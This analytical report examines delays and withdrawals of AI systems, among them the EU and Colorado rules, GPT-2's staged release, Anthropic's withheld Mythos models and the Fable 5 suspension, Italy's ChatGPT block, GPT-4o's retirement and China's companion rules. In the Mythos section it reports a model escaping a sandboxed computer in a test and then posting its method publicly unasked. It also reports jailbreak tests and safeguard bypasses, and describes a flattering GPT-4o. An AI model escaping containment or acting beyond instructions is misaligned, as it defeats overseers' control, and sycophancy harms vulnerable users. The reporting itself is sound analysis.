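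Under the law, the duties will start even if the standards are late again. Parliament and the Council wrote that the Commission should have the supporting documents ready in good time to "avoid further delays", but they set no penalty for failure. They could also pass another postponement, and companies that saw the first one have less reason to believe the second date will hold.

### Colorado's AI law

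Colorado also postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but not because it was waiting for standards. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, didn't discriminate unlawfully. When Polis signed it, he said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

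Legislators tried to amend the AI law in the spring of 2025 and failed. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a gap in the state budget, and put the law on the agenda. Technology companies, consumer groups and legislators couldn't agree on a new text, so the legislature changed only the date, to June 30, 2026. The extra five months gave legislators another regular session, from January to May, to negotiate. The new date was based on the legislature's calendar rather than on whether companies were ready to comply.

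In May 2026, with the federal government trying to override state AI laws, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to apply from January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them and letting them challenge the result. It drops the broad duty of care that companies had opposed. Companies in Colorado thus used the extra time to get a different law, whereas most of the EU's high-risk duties survived its delay.

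## Claude Mythos and other models withheld until safeguards were ready

Colorado and the European Union gave companies more time to meet a rule, but developers have also delayed their own products when no rule required it. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos models from ordinary customers for several months in 2026 because they were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a piece of text. Neither company set a release date when it announced the delay, so each had to decide later when it had waited long enough.

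### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts, so it published only a small version. In May it announced that larger ones would follow in stages. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

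| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Some researchers could already reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could train a model of this size |
| August 20 | 774 million | It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

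OpenAI never expected to keep the technology to itself, but it wanted to limit how many organisations would publish such a model at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In February, it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The third release and a long report came six months and six days later, so that promise probably set their date. The stages came about three months apart, an interval OpenAI didn't derive from the length of any test. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), staged releases have no standard time frame, and substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

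OpenAI did use the time for research. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe monitoring online forums for signs of plans to misuse GPT-2. They found some discussion but no working tools, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. They warned that governments and skilled criminal groups would be much harder to observe.

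OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the post that accompanied the full model in November, reported that people in a Cornell University survey gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The version already public had scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. The post also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and that OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text.

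In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful. To see why, suppose that 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written, and that a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind of post correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about 91 per cent would be.

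OpenAI therefore released the full model without the detector it had said was needed. It had a reasonable argument for doing so, because anyone determined to misuse such a model could build one or download one of the larger language models that other developers had released since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By its own account, the last part of the delay was meant more to set an example than to prevent misuse.

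### Mythos inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six others wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement. By 2026 he was running Anthropic, which had trained a model with much more serious abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that staff began using an early version on February 24, the day Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It also says that the decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from" the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. So neither the old promise nor the new one required Anthropic's best-known delay.

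Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. This was the company's first such review. The model passed, but early versions later did things that worried the company. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test, and it succeeded. The model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally.

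The 24-hour review was too short to find the problem, and a longer one might have missed it too, because Anthropic's automated tests couldn't imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the model misbehaved. The company learned that it needed different tests only by using the model. Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove this kind of risk, because the developer's own staff still use it.

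### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and reported that it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. On 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, the model succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model.

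Outside testers tried Claude Mythos on simulated networks. It was the first model to complete their corporate network attack, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks on its own. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on one that imitated industrial equipment. It did better the longer the testers let it run, so their results may understate what it could do.

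According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic limited them all to security work, so that they could repair their own products before attackers had anything comparable. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

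Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it did want to release models of the same class. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes Anthropic as saying it first needed "progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. Anthropic planned to try the new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. It gave no date and didn't say how well the safeguards would have to work.

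### The release of Fable 5 and its suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released a new Mythos-class model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safety classifiers that caught dangerous requests and passed them to a less capable system. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without those restrictions, available only to a small group of approved cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and researchers.

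Fable 5 was available for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Thubron reports in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* that Anthropic complained it had only 90 minutes to act. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The government's order therefore caused the suspension, although it didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

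Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly prompted the order by warning officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down*). Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want Fable 5 switched off.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report behind the warning. Mowshowitz quotes her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* as saying that the researchers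 had asked the models to repair faulty code and then done several steps by hand to produce test scripts. She thought this should never have led to an export control.

The government may have had other evidence. Thubron mentions an unconfirmed claim by Senator Mark Warner that Mythos 5 had broken into nearly all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. If true, this would explain the alarm, but it concerns the restricted model and is little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards worked. Restricting foreigners also doesn't fit the stated problem well, because an American could have used the same trick. Officials probably chose that restriction because export law let them act quickly.

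The order set no end date. Officials and Anthropic's technical staff discussed what evidence the company would have to provide, and people familiar with the talks said these improved after Amodei stopped taking part. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, once Anthropic had added and tested new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The government had already approved the return of Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, on June 26 for some American organisations that it trusted.

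Both engineering and negotiation probably affected how long the suspension lasted. If the new safeguards fixed a real weakness, some of the delay was technical, because they took time to build. But if Moussouris was right, there was little to fix, and Anthropic spent much of the 18 days finding out what would satisfy the government.

### Why Anthropic waited until June

Anthropic said it was waiting for safeguards before releasing the model widely, and its actions were consistent with that. It named the missing safeguards in advance, gave trusted users the model without them, and released the model widely once they worked. The April system card describes software that looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. Anthropic used this software to monitor approved partners without blocking their requests, and planned to have it block dangerous requests from the general public.

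Before the June launch, government bodies, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic also started keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said put some customers off. A company only pretending to need safeguards would have had little reason to risk losing customers this way.

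This evidence explains the delay better than it explains why the delay ended in June. Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to develop and to catch attacks quickly. Deciding how expensive is enough takes judgement, so Anthropic could probably have defended a release in May or August about as well.

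A shortage of computing capacity is the most plausible commercial explanation. It would lead to high prices, few customers and a wider release once the model became cheaper to run. According to draft documents leaked before the launch, the model was very expensive to serve, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release. Its price was five times that of Anthropic's previous best model. By June, the company could offer Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so any shortage must have eased.

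But a shortage of capacity doesn't explain why Anthropic chose partners who maintain important software and limited them to security work. It could have sold the same capacity to banks or drug companies for any purpose. It also gave away up to $100 million of use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the listed price. The shortage may have made the delay cheaper for Anthropic and influenced the choice of June, but the available evidence isn't enough to separate that effect from the time needed to finish the safeguards.

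Anthropic's claims about the threat have outside support, which would be less likely if the company had mainly wanted publicity. The announcement did bring publicity, and *Mythical monster* notes that Anthropic stood to profit once partners began paying. But the same article treats the participation of Google, a direct competitor, as a sign that the threat was credible. The outside testers' results also support the claims. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) later reported that Glasswing partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That count comes from Anthropic, but the partners would have noticed if it were invented.

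Government pressure would have left different evidence, such as an order before April 7 or official conditions for release. Anthropic did talk to officials about the model's abilities. Ta Nea's *Ντάριο Αμοντέι* (2026), a Greek newspaper article from April 18, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn American bank chiefs about Mythos. But the article describes their alarm as a reaction to a launch Anthropic had already restricted.

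On June 2, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary review process for new frontier models. The agencies could hardly have set one up and used it by June 9, so the order doesn't explain the release date. Government pressure clearly explains the 18-day suspension, but there is little sign that it caused the original delay.

### What the delay cost and how much time it gained

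In his October 21 reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei said of the Mythos delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He counted from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June, when they became generally available.

| Period in 2026 | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First wide internal use to general release | February 24 to June 9 | 105 |
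| Announcement to general release | April 7 to June 9 | 63 |
| Suspension under the government's order | June 12 to June 30 | 18 |
| General release to US government assessment of a rival model | June 9 to September 17 | 100 |

The 105 days overstate the extra delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway. The February version was an early one, and the company was still training the model to behave better. By April 7 the model was finished and partners were using it, so the 63 days after that are a better, though still rough, estimate.

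The lead Anthropic gave up was also mainly commercial. Its staff kept using Mythos for daily work, including research, while people outside the company had to wait. Anthropic therefore lost sales and some of its reputation for having the best product on the market, but withholding the model needn't have slowed development of the next one. Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue, but the claim is plausible because customers usually pay most for a model while nobody else offers anything as good.

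The benefit depended on how long it took others to catch up. A developer can reduce the risk from attackers only until they can get similar abilities elsewhere:

longest useful delay = date a comparable unguarded model appears − date the withheld model could have been released

By September, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against the Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival look careless, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also found the model's cyber abilities strong in its own assessment, published on September 17.

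If Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview on April 7, delaying its release could have been useful for about 163 days at most. This is an upper limit because GLM-5.3 was already available when the government published its assessment. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from the public for the first 63 days. For most of the remaining 100, it relied on Fable 5's safeguards and gave only approved users the version without them. A longer delay would have made attacks less likely only if the safeguards were weak, and it couldn't have helped much after September.

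In August 2019, six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said nobody had yet publicly released a model of the same size. By November, others had released larger ones. The useful delay was thus between six and nine months, even though GPT-2 was far easier to build than Mythos. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but in both, a developer that was clearly ahead had less than a year before others caught up.

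How much defenders can do in that time depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos describes an optimistic case in which software contains "a huge but finite pool of flaws". Each repair would then leave attackers with fewer flaws to use, and a five-month head start could have lasting benefits. In his pessimistic case, each new model reveals kinds of flaws nobody had imagined, so defenders would need another head start every time. After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a repair and users have to install it. Smaller software makers outside the group of about 50 partners had no head start until June.

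### GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its strongest cyber functions, which would be most useful to an attacker, to a small group of selected testers. Customers can use the model for other work. This is closer to how Anthropic separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in June than to how it withheld Mythos Preview in April.

A developer gives up less with this restriction than by withholding the whole model, so it is weaker evidence that the company would sacrifice a lot for safety. The restriction may also last longer, because OpenAI loses few customers by keeping it. However, everyone is using a model that could do the dangerous work if someone found a way around the controls. The restriction also doesn't address the danger from a developer's own agents, a danger that led OpenAI to pause some of its training in 2026.

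GLM-5.3 was freely available the same month, so the restriction mainly protects against whatever Astra can do that GLM-5.3 cannot. OpenAI might also try to relax the restriction under its framework's clause about competitors, but it would have a technical reason only if attackers could already get much the same help from GLM-5.3.

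## Restricting AI that people already use: ChatGPT in Italy and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Ordinary customers lost nothing they had been using when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Taking away a working service is harder, because people have already built habits, jobs or even friendships around it. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI itself removed a popular model, GPT-4o, then restored it within a day. In July 2026, Chinese companies switched off AI companions that some users had talked to for years.

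### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is much harder to change. American cars had reached that point by 1972, when the smog was obvious but nobody believed the EPA would shut the factories.

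People who want early regulation of AI can turn the dilemma into an argument:

1. Nobody can predict most effects of a technology before many people use it.
2. As its use spreads, people and firms organise their lives and work around it.
3. Restricting it then costs them more, so they resist more.
4. A government that waits for clear evidence will therefore act when resistance is strongest.
5. It should therefore act early, before it has the evidence.

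The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. If the first step is true, a government that acts early doesn't know what to restrict and may ban something harmless while missing the real danger. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later.

The first step is also weaker for AI than it was for cars, because developers can test for some dangers before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos's hacking abilities. Tests are much less useful for effects that take months of ordinary use to develop, such as attachment to a chatbot. The third step depends on the alternatives, because someone who can switch to a similar product in a minute has little reason to resist a restriction, however often she uses the old one.

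The argument that it will soon be too late to restrict chatbots is political when a company runs the chatbot on its own computers. The company can switch it off whether it has a hundred users or hundreds of millions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after its release, but the number of people who would object grows over time. There is also a technical reason to act early when anyone can download a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Neither reason implies a specific deadline, since people come to depend on a product gradually.

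### Number of users and strength of feeling

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch, and 800 million in October 2025. Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and 9.7 per cent in August 2025.

Many young people use AI. The Straits Times' *'Like my lover'* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, also from 2025, in which over 60 per cent had used AI and more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

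These figures don't show how strongly people would object to a restriction. A company or regulator hears only from the users who take the trouble to complain:

complaints = number of users × share who complain

If ten million people use a feature casually and one in a thousand would complain about losing it, removing it would produce 10,000 complaints. Removing a feature with 40,000 devoted users would produce 20,000 if half of them complained. Opinion polls measure something different from complaints, because they include people who don't use AI.

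### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy, as The Decoder (2023) reported.

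OpenAI then met with the regulator, the Garante, and proposed some changes. The Garante set its terms on April 11 and summarised them the next day in *ChatGPT* (2023).

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Explain how it uses personal data and on what legal basis; ask Italian users to confirm that they are adults; let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data |
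| May 15 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, the web and in newspapers |
| May 31 | Submit a plan for checking users' ages |
| September 30 | Have a system that keeps out children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent |

ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met the April 30 demands. The regulator didn't explain how it chose the deadlines, but they roughly match the difficulty of the work. A company can write a privacy notice and add a form to its website in nineteen days, while a reliable age check takes longer to build. OpenAI had also helped shape the demands (Mondaq, 2023), so it probably knew it could meet the first deadline.

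ChatGPT came back on April 28, two days before the target date. OpenAI had published more about how it used data, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and added an age check at sign-up (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The regulator said it accepted the return because of these improvements. The length of the block therefore depended on when OpenAI met the conditions.

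Italian programmers complained online about losing a tool they used every day, but there is no sign that their complaints softened the demands. The number of users probably mattered more, because it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to comply before Italians could get used to a competitor.

OpenAI had less reason to hurry once the service was back. In November 2024, the regulator fined it €15 million, partly for failing to run the information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, because responsibility for OpenAI had passed to the Irish regulator. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, stresses that the judges didn't decide whether the accusations were true. If they were, OpenAI met the deadline it had to meet to restore the service but missed the one for the campaign.

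### What programmers did without ChatGPT

The block began suddenly and affected only one country, which makes it useful for measuring how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT. While the block was still in force, two economists at Monash University published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They later replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024).

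Both analyses compare the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days:

effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

For example, if the share of Italian programmers who post work on a given day rises from 23 to 24 per cent while the share elsewhere falls from 23 to 22 per cent, the estimated effect is an increase of two percentage points. The method assumes that without the block, the Italian share would have changed by the same amount as the share elsewhere.

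A third study, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, applied the same method over a longer period.

| Study | Programmers | Period of the block studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | About 8,200 in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days, then the next three | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days among people who listed an employer or other organisation |
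| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No clear change in total output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The 50 per cent drop refers to a rare event, as only about 2.4 per cent of these programmers released a finished version of their software on an average day. The researchers found no clear change in other measures of output, and releases returned to normal after two days.

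In the larger analysis, the block's effects depended on programmers' experience. People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 per cent more likely than usual to produce something on each of the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported problems.

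Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that ChatGPT raised the productivity of beginners most. They also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less during the block. The different lengths of the studies may explain part of the disagreement. In four days a programmer can finish work she has already planned, while the effects of learning more slowly take weeks to appear. But in a longer study, other events also have more time to affect one country and not another.

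Many Italians looked for a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google's index of interest in VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher in Italy on the first working day than the researchers estimated it would have been without the block, and averaged about 21 points higher over the whole week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, was about 9 per cent higher that week. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid such tools on work computers.

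Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. The studies measure the loss of one product when others were available, so they probably understate the harm that a ban on all AI coding tools would have done. The loss would also be greater today because the tools are far better. ChatGPT already had many users in 2023, but a four-week block did only modest damage, which is evidence against using the number of users to judge how hard a technology has become to restrict.

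### The first removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users liked its warm, agreeable manner. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning.

Users protested at once, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work, including creative work, to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

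OpenAI brought GPT-4o back more because of how strongly people objected than because of how many did. It attributed the reversal to a "subset" of its subscribers, and people who used ChatGPT for free didn't get the model back. OpenAI loses money as soon as a subscriber cancels, and keeping an old model running for paying customers was a fairly cheap way to avoid that. OpenAI reversed its decision for commercial reasons, since nobody had discovered in those 24 hours that GPT-4o was safer or better than the company had thought.

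### The final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, this time with fifteen days' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day, and that its newer models had improved enough to make the change workable.

The 0.1 per cent figure would mean about 800,000 people if it applied to all 800 million weekly users, and somewhat fewer if OpenAI was counting only the people who use ChatGPT on a typical day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only subscribers could choose a model. If 5 per cent of users paid (an invented share), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The figure was therefore low partly because OpenAI decided in August to restore GPT-4o only for subscribers.

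Users again objected strongly, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. The remaining users didn't obviously care less than before, but there were fewer of them, they had a better replacement, and they had had six months to prepare. OpenAI seems to have been able to ignore them because they were so few.

GPT-4o also raised serious safety concerns. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them about suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the boy's death. A model that agrees with nearly everything may be dangerous for someone who is delusional or suicidal, and the people most attached to it may include those it harms most. A company can therefore treat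 a user's passionate message about the model as a reason to keep it or to withdraw it.

The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to retire GPT-4o, but in January the company justified the retirement by the model's low use and the quality of its replacements. It also kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own products. That decision fits better with a worry mainly about lonely people talking to the model every night than with a belief that it was too dangerous for anyone to use.

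OpenAI probably chose February 13 through routine product planning, whatever its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. In November it had announced that it would retire GPT-5 three months later, and it put GPT-4o on the same schedule.

### China's rules on AI companions

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on July 15. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

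Companies may not design these services to make users emotionally dependent or to damage their relationships with other people. The service must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and it must be able to recognise severe distress and intervene. ABP Live's *China Is Shutting Down AI Girlfriends And Virtual Family Members* explains that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and that children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any humanlike AI.

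The rules don't forbid adults from having an AI companion, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suspended or removed the features that let users create their own characters on Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. NetEase closed its companion app, Miaoshi. IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* reports that users had created more than eight million characters on Doubao alone, though one person can create many characters and stop using most of them.

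The fines are too small to explain such a strong response from companies of this size. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if a user's life or health is seriously harmed. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* reports that the authorities can also stop a service from accepting new users or close it. The rules also don't make clear when a friendly character begins to "excessively cater to users". Three months may have been too short to build reliable checks for age and distress, or the companies may have decided that the features weren't worth the trouble. Either way, they responded to the deadline by withdrawing the product, which didn't necessarily lead to a safer one.

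Many heartbroken users saved their conversations and posted farewells on social media. One woman who had talked to the same companion for more than two years wrote that he was "like my family, like my lover" and that her heart felt hollow. Doubao let users export their records until mid-October, but they couldn't move their characters to another service.

The messages show how strongly some people felt, but not how many of the people behind those eight million characters agreed with them. The rules still took effect on the planned date. Chinese users had fewer ways to pressure their government than American subscribers had to pressure OpenAI, and they couldn't easily switch to ChatGPT, which isn't available in China.

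Users' strong attachment also counted against them, because officials had written the rules to prevent emotional dependence. A user who said she couldn't live without her companion was describing the problem the government wanted to solve. In Collingridge's dilemma, by the time there is evidence that a technology is harmful, people depend on it, which makes it harder to restrict. Here the dependence was itself the evidence of harm, and officials could hardly have known how strong it would become before millions of people had tried the product.

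Shutting down an AI companion doesn't relieve the loneliness that may have led someone to use it. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who want social comfort. Geo News' *China shuts down AI girlfriends, boyfriends, leaving users heartbroken* (2026) describes a 24-year-old who got an expert to help extract her AI boyfriend's saved memories and planned to recreate him on another platform. If many people do the same, some may end up on small services that are less likely to notice when a user is in distress.

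## American public opinion, elections and AI regulation

China's rules on AI companions took effect on schedule, regardless of how users felt about losing their companions. American legislators have to win elections, and polls since at least 2023 have found that most Americans want AI to slow down or the government to regulate it more. Yet by the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting frontier models.

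### What the polls measured

People can use AI, distrust it, worry about it and want the government to regulate it, and still vote based on other issues. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

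Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest record of changes in opinion. It surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on March 19–23, 2026, and repeated several questions from April 2025. In an October 2026 poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults about the speed of AI development, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's poll from the same month, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), asked registered voters what mattered to their vote for Congress.

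| Measure | Question in short | Latest answer | April 2025 | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Have you used AI to research topics you are curious about? | 51% yes | 37% | Quinnipiac University |
| Trust | How often can you trust information from AI? | 21% most or almost all of the time | About the same | Quinnipiac University |
| Concern | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 55% more harm | 44% | Quinnipiac University |
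| Speed | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Not asked | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Regulation | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% not enough | 69% | Quinnipiac University |
| Vote | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% very important | Not asked | Pew Research Center |

Question wording affects the numbers, but the majority for more regulation doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing. Quinnipiac's question on regulation offered a choice between enough and not enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount". Of those adults, 68 per cent chose too little and 8 per cent chose too much.

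Public support for slowing AI predates the hacking incidents of 2026. In July 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favours caution paid for that survey, but later polls by organisations without that stake give similar results. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it, because they also hoped for medical discoveries and thought the country had to stay ahead of China.

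### Whether support for limits falls as use rises

Collingridge's dilemma implies that people come to resist restrictions on a technology as they depend on it. If so, heavy users of AI should be less supportive of regulation than people who never use it. The Annenberg survey grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Use in the past month | Share of adults | Government has done too little | About the right amount | AI will be bad for the country |
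|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 71% | 15% | 54% |
| Once to a few times | 45% | 70% | 21% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 63% | 29% | 29% |

Heavy users are far less pessimistic about AI, but nearly two-thirds of them still want more regulation. The eight-point gap in support for regulation between them and non-users could be due to chance, since the margin of error for comparing groups of this size is about nine points. A similar gap appeared in the February and March round, but most of the respondents were the same people.

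Even if the gap is real, heavier use of AI can't reduce support by much. If every American became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do now, the share saying "too little" would fall from 68 to 63 per cent. The true effect could well be smaller, because people who already like AI probably choose to use it more.

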